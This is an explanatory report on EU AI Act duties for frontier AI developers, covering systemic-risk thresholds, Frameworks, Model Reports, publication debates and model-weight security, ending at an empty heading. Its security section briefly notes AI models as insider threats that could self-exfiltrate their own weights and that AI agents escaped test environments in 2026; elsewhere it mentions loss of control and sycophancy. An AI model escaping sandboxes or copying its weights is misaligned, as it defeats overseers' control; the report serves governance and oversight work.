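# How frontier AI developers report safety and security to European regulators, and what can be verified

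## The EU rules, and who reports to whom

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers AI models, the large trained networks that companies can use to build chatbots, coding tools or search engines. Developers of the most capable models must identify and reduce large-scale risks, keep their models secure, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers and receives their reports. Because the developers write the reports about themselves, the system's usefulness depends on how far others can check what they report.

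### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows for exceptions, so a model that meets these criteria may not count, and one that doesn't meet them may.

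The stricter duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial *Article 55* page, covers risks that are specific to highly capable models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

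In practice, whether a model belongs to this class depends mostly on its training compute. The Act presumes that it does once that compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

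Providers calculate for themselves the compute figure that determines whether a model meets the threshold. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model has met the threshold or it becomes known that it will. This means a provider may submit the notification during training. In it, the provider may argue that the model, despite its compute, is not as capable as the leading models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider is told of the decision. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

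A provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers both inside and outside the EU. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so most firms that build products on a frontier model never take on these duties.

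"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the Union for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model that a company keeps in-house can still count as being on the market if it serves internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. It is debatable whether this covers an unreleased model that helps to write a company's commercial software. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

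The AI Office is a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. The Office alone supervises general-purpose models, and a national authority that needs a developer's technical documentation can ask the Office to request it. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a line to the Act requiring the Office to have adequate resources for enforcement. That line does not change the budgetary procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise.

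### What Articles 53 and 55 require

The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep its technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date and to hand it over on request. The provider must also give usable information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

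Article 55 adds the following for models with systemic risk:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider must document it.
- **Risk mitigation.** The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use.
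- **Incident reporting.** The provider must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.
- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, for instance against theft.

Of these, only incident reporting requires a developer to send the AI Office anything without being asked. Article 55 sets no date for submitting evaluation results or a description of security measures. A developer that did only what the two articles explicitly require would keep its documentation ready and wait for the Office to ask for it.

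The articles also include little on how anyone should check the documents' contents. The word "verifiable" appears in them once, where Article 53 empowers the Commission to set measurement and calculation methods for the technical documentation, in particular for training compute and energy use. Neither article gives the Commission a similar power over how developers measure a model's dangerous capabilities.

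### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains what the Act's general phrases, such as "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", require of developers. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote the Code in a process that also included companies and other interested parties. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the Code came out on 10 July, little more than three weeks before the duties began to apply. According to the law firm Metaverse Law, the Commission issued a formal opinion on 1 August that the Code was adequate, and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, reached the same view.

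The Code of Practice has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and apply to all providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The regular safety paperwork comes from this chapter, under which a signatory commits to writing a Framework and Model Reports. The Framework is a standing document on how the company assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risks, and each Model Report covers one model's risks, tests and safeguards. Both go to the AI Office.

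Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not guarantee that a company has obeyed the law. Articles 53 and 55 let a provider "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a formal European technical standard that the Commission has requested. Compliance with such a standard brings a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. A recital in Regulation 2026/1744 now makes explicit that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission could therefore accept that a developer had carried out every measure in the Code and still find a breach of Article 55, though it would be awkward to bring such a case after declaring the Code adequate.

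The same Regulation rewrote part of Article 56, the article on codes. The Commission can no longer approve a code by an implementing act, a binding legal instrument. It must instead assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its assessment. Article 53 still mentions providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the recital makes clear that an assessment of adequacy is now enough.

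In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies, and a provider without a systemic-risk model may choose to sign the safety chapter. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same safety reporting commitments as Anthropic and OpenAI but must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Commission warns that some signatures take time to appear, so a company's absence does not prove that it refused to sign.

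A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under the Act but must show in its own way how it meets them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code tells non-signatories to report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. This gives companies a real incentive to sign, and they may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and must invite signatories to sign any new version.

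Signatories send the Office documents on a known schedule and to a common outline, which makes it easier to compare one developer with another. A non-signatory's account may be just as thorough, or more so, but the company decides how to organise it, and the Office has to find any gaps.

### Dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to providers that place new models on the market. During the first year, the AI Office offered to work closely with providers, especially signatories, and promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including with fines. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for two years a provider may have to comply for a new model but not for its predecessor, even if both are in daily use.

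Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. It did not postpone the obligations for general-purpose models, although much of the coverage described it as a postponement. The Regulation amends neither Article 53 nor Article 55, and the law firm Steptoe also reads it as neither suspending nor deferring those obligations.

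### The channels

Providers send some of these documents to the AI Office routinely and others only when it asks, and a few become public. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list what providers must submit through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents. Most of the Code's deadlines given below come from a plain-language summary, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

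| Document | Who sends it | When | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Every provider of such a model | Within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it | The Commission |
| Framework | Signatories of the safety chapter | Signatory confirms it within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release; the AI Office gets access within five business days | The AI Office, without redactions |
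| Model Report | Signatories of the safety chapter | By release, with updates as the risks change | The AI Office |
| Account of alternative measures | Providers that have not signed | No fixed schedule comparable to the Code's | The AI Office |
| Serious-incident report | Every provider of a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the Code adds deadlines by severity, such as two days for critical infrastructure | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
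| Technical documentation | Every provider, except for qualifying open-source models without systemic risk | On request; under the Code, signatories keep it for at least ten years after release | The AI Office and national authorities; companies that build on the model receive a separate set |
| Summary of training content | Every provider of a general-purpose model | Once the duties apply to the model | Anyone |
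| Summary of the Framework and Model Report | Signatories of the safety chapter | Where publication is necessary to reduce risk, with an exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" | Anyone |

The last column matters most for outsiders. Articles 53 and 55 apply the Act's confidentiality rule to everything the authorities obtain under them, including trade secrets. A researcher or journalist can read the summary of training content, which is more about data and copyright than danger, and perhaps a high-level summary of the safety documents. Many developers also publish a system card at release, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. System cards are not on the Commission's list of submissions, and readers cannot assume that the Model Report has the same contents.

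The Commission describes EU SEND, the official channel, as ensuring the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of the information that providers share. For a transmission system, integrity and authenticity mean that a file arrived unaltered and came from the company whose name is on it. They do not show whether the evaluation described in the file was any good, so the AI Office has to establish that by other means.

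## What a developer tells the AI Office about a model's risks

A signatory's Framework contains its standing rules on risk. In each Model Report, the signatory applies those rules to a particular model and argues that releasing it is acceptable. Anyone judging a launch needs both documents, because a Model Report can at most show that a model stayed within limits the signatory set for itself.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out these duties as numbered commitments, each divided into measures. Commitment 1 covers the Framework and Commitment 7 the Model Report. Commitments 2 to 6 cover the work behind both documents, from listing the risks to choosing safety mitigations (Commitment 5) and security mitigations (Commitment 6).

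### Setting the limits: the Framework

Under Commitment 2, a signatory must always consider four risks:

- that the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging;
- that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- that the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- that the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

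The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and write scenarios of how each might happen.

For each of the four risks, the Framework sets out "systemic risk tiers" and outlines the safeguards the company would need at each one. Each tier is defined by what a model can do, in terms the company can measure, and at least one tier must lie beyond anything the model has reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the non-profit research group wrote for an imaginary developer, gives a worked example. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches the sample tier for cyber offence when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must have security that would stop most malicious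 attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough for the tier.

The eight-hour line is METR's choice. The Code lets each company set the level of each tier, so one developer could draw the line at eight hours and another at forty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists differences among published frameworks in how companies define tiers and thresholds, how often they test, and how much buffer they leave between test results and thresholds. The AI Office therefore gets documents that share an outline but set limits it cannot easily compare.

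The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin below the limit, in case the tests missed some of what the model can do, the model improves after testing, or users find ways around the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure. METR's imaginary developer might, for instance, apply the eight-hour safeguards to any model that can manage six-hour challenges. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

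The Framework also includes a list of trigger points for quick tests during development. METR's template suggests testing each time the effective training compute doubles, and before the developer gives the model new tools or opens it to new teams. Another part is a forecast of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must state the assumptions behind it. The AI Office can check the forecast by waiting to see when such a model appears, but it can check few other claims in these documents this way.

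The company must assess its Framework at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if something has undermined it. It must check whether the rules suit its models now and over the coming year, and whether it has followed them, listing any breaches and the reasons for them. A regulator would want to read that list, but Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office automatic access only to the Framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for the assessment.

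A company must give the Office its unredacted Framework within five business days of "confirming" it, which means granting whatever approvals the company's own procedures require.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but says that making them decide in advance is a safeguard because it stops them from shifting the limit to suit a launch. This safeguard is limited, because a company may update its Framework when it sees fit, and the Code sets no minimum interval between loosening a risk tier and releasing a model that benefits. The company must explain the change in a changelog, but it has five business days to hand it over, so the Office could learn of a last-minute change after the model is already on sale.

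### Making the case: the Model Report

The Model Report starts with a description of the model (Measure 7.1). This description outlines the architecture and covers the training method and data, the model's abilities and tendencies, and the versions the company offers. The company must also describe how people have used the model and are likely to use it, including the company's own use of the model to build, oversee or test other models.

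The developer must also specify how it intends the model to behave: the principles the model should follow, which instructions take priority, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* gives "Don't be sycophantic", from OpenAI's published specification, as an example of such a principle. A specification gives the Office something to test the model against. If a model flatters users despite that rule, anyone with access to the model can show the discrepancy.

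Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a company might argue that a model with expert knowledge of pathogens is safe to release because a filter blocks dangerous questions. That argument would fail if someone published a reliable way around the filter, and the report should acknowledge this. When such a condition occurs, the company must update the report. The report also describes how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

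The evidence comes under Measure 7.3. The company must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and for each evaluation explain:

- what the tasks were and how it ran and scored them;
- how it elicited the model's abilities, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time or extra training;
- how the scores compare with those of humans, where that applies, and across versions of the model and test settings.

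Elicitation matters because a low score can mean either that a model is incapable or that the testers didn't try hard enough. The report must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model to the risk once safeguards are in place, which shows how much depends on the safeguards. If a model is dangerous without its filter, the safety case depends on how well the filter works.

For each relevant evaluation, the company attaches at least five random samples of what went into the model and what came out. A sample might be a question and its answer, or the full record of an attempt at a long task. Under the Code, the samples are meant to help others interpret the results independently. For example, a reader may notice that the model failed a hacking task because the test software crashed, which a table of scores would not reveal. Random selection is meant to stop the company from picking flattering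 samples, although the company draws them itself. The company must also include any record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and supply a sufficiently large number of further random samples if the Office asks.

The Code is less strict about risk estimates. Measure 3.4 requires the company to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but allows a verbal rating such as "moderate". The Office can ask how the company arrived at "moderate", but a rating that vague is hard to prove wrong.

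Under the rest of Measure 7.3, the report describes every safety measure and its limitations, as well as the company's security measures. It also outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ from it.

Under Measure 7.4, the company must include any available reports by independent external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. If it used no such evaluators, it must justify that. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a training technique that greatly increases efficiency, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

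Commitment 10 requires signatories to keep more detailed documentation, including descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safety measures, and a record of the key decisions in the risk assessment. They hand this over only on request. Smaller companies may write shorter Model Reports, and any company may cover several models in one report if it cannot explain one without the others.

### One launch, date by date

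The table shows how the timetable applies to an invented company, Halden, whose first model with systemic risk is Halden 4.

| Date | What Halden does | The rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Notifies the Commission that the model will pass the compute threshold | The notification duty in Article 52 |
| 5 February | Confirms its Framework | The deadline is 8 February, four weeks after the notification; the other limit, two weeks before release, falls on 15 February |
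| 12 February | Gives the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 1 March | Releases the model in the EU and sends an interim report | The full Model Report is due at release, unless the company qualifies for a delay |
| 22 March | Sends the full Model Report | The delay may last up to 15 business days |
| 2 June | Completes a new risk assessment and confirms an updated report, because it wants to let the model operate a web browser | The company must finish both before it makes a deliberate, material change available |
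| 7 June | Switches on the browser tool | |
| 9 June | Sends the AI Office the updated report | Five business days after confirmation |
| 9 December | Sends the next update | At least every six months for a company's most capable models |
| 1 March 2028 | Assesses its Framework | Every 12 months from release |

For three weeks in March, people across the EU can use Halden 4 while the Office has the company's conclusion without most of the evidence. Halden's interim report has to include its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes to the risks, but it doesn't have to include the evaluation results, the random samples or the external reports. The Code allows this only if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith.

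Similarly, in June Halden must finish its assessment before switching on the browser tool, but it can send the report two days afterwards. The Office can use these documents to review Halden's decisions, but not to approve them in advance.

Halden has a looser deadline for updates prompted by events it did not plan. If a serious incident occurs, or a better test shows that the original assessment was materially wrong, Halden must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. Halden could skip the December update if the model's abilities and tendencies had not changed since the last report, or if it were about to release a more capable model within a month. Every updated report must include a changelog.

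### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Developers often release small or cheap models alongside their flagships, and repeating every step for each would add work but give the regulator little new information. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore reduces a developer's duties for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model".

A reference model must either have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable and have a Model Report at the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. In both cases, the company needs enough insight into how the model works, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, if it scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, and if no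 known difference between the two would materially raise the risk. The company compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model may qualify for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk.

A developer whose model qualifies is not required to have independent external evaluators test it before release, give such evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. It must still assess the model and file a Model Report that justifies using the exemption. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the requirements it skipped.

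The exemption makes sense for a stripped-down version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It is harder to defend when the reference model dates from before July 2025, because that model may never have gone through the kind of assessment the Code requires. Small gains in capability could also add up to a large one over several releases without any external evaluator having tested the later models. The Code lets a company disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and a model that qualifies for the exemption can become the reference for the next one once its own assessment and report are complete. The rule that there must be no other reason for concern ought to prevent this, but it relies on the company to notice that the gains have added up.

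### What the public can read

Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The signatory may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Even when a summary is required, it need not contain much.

| Subject | What the AI Office gets in the Model Report | What a published summary must contain |
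|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | All relevant results, the methods and random samples | A high-level description of the risk assessment results |
| Safeguards | All safety and security measures, with the limits of the safety measures | A high-level description |
| Reasons for release | The full justification and the conditions under which it would fail | Nothing specific |
| Outside reports | Those available, within the limits of confidentiality | Nothing specific |
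| Intended behaviour | The specification and system prompt | Nothing specific |
| Next six months | An outline of development plans | Nothing specific |

Many developers publish more than this. OpenAI issued a system card for its coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, and Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026. Such documents can attract detailed criticism. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites METR's May 2026 review of the section on risks from automated research and development in Anthropic's report.

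The talk *The EU Code of Practice* described Model Reports as "basically system cards" that companies give to the AI Office. That describes the subject matter fairly, but the Code prescribes what goes into a Model Report, whereas a company chooses what goes into its system card. If a system card doesn't mention a test, a reader can't tell whether the company never ran it or chose not to publish the result. The Office can tell from a Model Report, provided the company has followed the rule on disclosing all relevant results.

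High-level descriptions can also hide serious failures. An average safety score, for example, doesn't distinguish a model that is fairly safe throughout from one that is usually very safe but occasionally fails badly. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted by the Code's four risks. They put each harmful request to the models in several wordings and settings and scored the answers for safety. When they counted only a model's worst answer to each item, instead of the average, scores out of 100 fell by 14 to 37 points. Some fall was inevitable, since a worst score can't be higher than an average, and a human reviewer judged that 17% of a sample of the altered requests no longer tested the same harm.

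### How the published frameworks score

None of the studies discussed here scores companies against the final Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It matches each measure in the Code's third draft with passages from companies' public documents, which shows where a practice already had a precedent but doesn't score the companies.

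*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scored higher than "we may consider". The median total was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

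Some of the companies' lowest scores were in areas where the Code sets requirements. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Measure 4.1 calls for measurable tiers and justified acceptance criteria. No company scored above 10% on looking for unfamiliar kinds of risk, though the Code requires both a search beyond the four standard risks and open-ended testing.

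The scores measure what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do, and not whether they comply with the Code. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions but are not based on it, and they describe the criteria as aspirational. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. SaferAI had helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. Only seven of the twelve companies appear on the European Commission's September 2026 list as having signed at least the safety chapter. Some of what is missing in public may be in the Model Reports. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, but a signatory must give the Office its estimates. The study does show that the companies' published promises give outsiders little to hold them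 to.

Companies also change these promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of published frameworks, and checked whether each company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would alert a reader to each material change. The accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies gave no clear notice of 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment.

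The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the entries, with no second human coder. He also counted a commitment as weakened when it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, which raises the share of weakenings. The pattern still matters for the Code, which relies on changelogs to reveal such changes. The AI Office receives every version and can compare the texts itself, but outsiders sometimes can't. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its better-known scaling policy, has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosted them.

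### The argument over publication

CSET criticises the Code for requiring so little publication, arguing that this significantly reduces outside scrutiny of developers' safety practices. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish when it is "necessary" to assess or reduce risk. Publication will nearly always be necessary if scrutiny by independent researchers is a normal part of assessing risk, but hardly ever if review by the AI Office is enough. The Code doesn't settle which reading is right, and the company decides in the first instance.

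There are good reasons to keep much of a Model Report private. It lists the limitations of the safeguards, which would help someone trying to defeat them. Random samples from a test of biological or hacking skills may contain dangerous instructions. Descriptions of new architectures and six-month plans would help competitors. Confidentiality may also make reports more honest, since a company that expects rivals, journalists and litigants to read its report has a motive to write less. On this view, the public loses little because an official with unredacted access reads the report on the public's behalf.

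Supporters of publication can answer that the official may miss something or lack the time to look, and that nobody outside would know. Outsiders have already used public documents to catch discrepancies. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing to share evaluation results. They add that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped, and that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. All this happened before or just as the EU duties began, so it did not breach the Code. But people could make the comparison only because both versions of the framework were public.

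Defenders of confidentiality might reply that published results can mislead. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to use their public dashboard of risk scores, 20 felt they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent. The sample was small and participants rated their own understanding. The finding supports publishing results with better explanations, and is only a weak reason to withhold them.

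The case for secrecy is much stronger for Model Reports than for Frameworks. A company can describe a Framework's tiers, acceptance criteria and procedures without teaching anyone to build a weapon. Many developers already publish their Frameworks, and California now requires large developers to do so. For Model Reports, the summary could reasonably include the reasons for release and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, but leave out the samples and security details. The Code does not prevent a company from publishing more, and under Measure 7.7 a company can even submit a Model Report by sending the Office a public link.

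Zhu proposes a more limited reform that would require companies that publish a framework to list every commitment they change. Anthropic comes close to this for its scaling policy, having published a marked-up copy of each revision since version 2.2. Zhu checked one of those revisions in full and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes. Such a list would reveal no trade secrets, because both versions of the text are already public.

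## What a developer tells the AI Office about its security

The security information in a Model Report has the strongest case for secrecy and is the hardest part to check. Most of it concerns the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (the Code calls them parameters). *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains that a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. The developer's filters and usage monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy.

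### The Security Goal

Commitment 6 of the European Commission's Code requires signatories to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. Under Measure 6.1, each company must first define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security is meant to withstand. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later.

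When a developer names the attackers its security is meant to stop, it makes a claim that could be false. For example, "a well-funded criminal group could not copy our weights" is false if such a group has a workable way in, whereas "we take security seriously" is too vague to refute.

The Code's glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target, and these two conditions matter as much as the budget. RAND warns against judging an attack by its full price, because well-equipped attackers reuse tools they have already built. The Code's EUR 1 million covers only what the group spends on this one target.

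The Code has no comparable benchmark for state attackers. They fall under "other expected threat actors", so a developer has to include them only if it expects them. The developer of one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no intelligence service is interested in it, but the Code lets the developer make the initial judgement. The AI Office can object that a developer has planned for too weak an attacker, or that its measures would not stop the attacker it did plan for. A developer with excellent defences against criminals may still face the first objection.

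The Code's definition of insiders covers senior management, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, and AI models. A model that runs inside a company's systems may be able to reach its own weights, and the Code uses "self-exfiltration" for a model copying them out of secure storage. A Security Goal therefore has to protect a model's weights from the model itself as well as from people. Accidental leaks also count as insider threats.

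### The measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 of the Code lists security objectives and pairs each with a measure. Some of the measures are ordinary office security, such as multi-factor authentication, email filters against phishing, prompt software updates, and a guest network separate from the work network. Most of the rest concern model weights the developer has not published, including those of any model it offers only through an online service.

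The company keeps a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores weights, and sets up alerts for when weights are copied to devices it doesn't manage. RAND treats this kind of centralisation as a prerequisite for many other controls, since a company can't protect copies it has lost track of. The talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops.

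To make a stolen file useless, the company encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypts the weights only into temporary memory for legitimate use. Where appropriate, it also uses confidential computing, in which the processor shields the weights while the model is running. The hardware can attest to what software it is running, which might one day serve as proof to outsiders.

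**Limiting access.** Only named people and necessary software may access the weights, and the company reviews the list at least every six months. It restricts entry to data centres and hardens the software through which staff use the weights, for instance by capping how fast data can leave. RAND notes that the weights of frontier models run to terabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days, which would give the security team time to notice.

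**Guarding against insiders.** The company runs background checks on people who may get access to the weights and trains staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. It runs models in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop them from reaching other systems, and checks training data for signs of tampering. AI agents got out of test environments in 2026, so the AI Office has good reason to ask how a developer tested its sandboxes.

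The last group of measures tests the company's defences through external security reviews, frequent red-teaming (in which a hired team attacks the company's systems), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and tests of employees' integrity. The company must also run software that detects intruders and have a team to respond to its alerts.

These duties continue until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if it has stopped selling the model. The company may introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

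A developer may replace any listed measure with its own if the substitute achieves the same objective, but it must justify each substitution in the Model Report. For example, the Code lists a policy on removable media to address the risk of infected portable devices. A company could physically block its USB ports instead. That would probably be safer, because a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, according to RAND. This flexibility is sensible, because a rigid list would soon be out of date, but it means the Office has to judge whether each substitute works as well as the listed measure, not just check that the listed measures are in place.

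The Model Report also sets out the Security Goal, all the security measures, and how those measures meet the goal. Measure 7.3 requires less detail on security than on model evaluations and safety measures. It does not require a sample of security evidence, such as an extract from the access logs, or a list of known weaknesses. The Office can ask for more, and the Commission asked questions about security in August 2026.

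### The exemption for weaker models

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief has little to gain from stealing a model worse than one available for free. Each time another company releases a stronger downloadable model, the commitment may stop applying to some closed models, even though they haven't changed.

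The Code doesn't specify whether an "inferior" closed model has to be worse than a downloadable rival at everything, or at the skills behind each risk. A closed model might be worse at most things but better at finding software flaws. The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, by contrast, is assessed separately for each risk. Given the purpose of the commitment, under the cautious reading a model that is better at something dangerous would not qualify for the "inferior" exemption.

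Even a clearly weaker model may be worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to its report on weights, points out that a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build it. Such techniques are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms.

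The techniques can also leak without the weights, through source code, documents or a conversation at a conference. The specific protections in Appendix 4 are for weights, so a developer could truthfully report that it carries out every measure there and still lose the techniques that would let a rival build a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim to protect weights and techniques to different levels. A reader of a Model Report therefore needs to know whether a claim of strong security covers the weights, the techniques or both.

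### RAND's five levels

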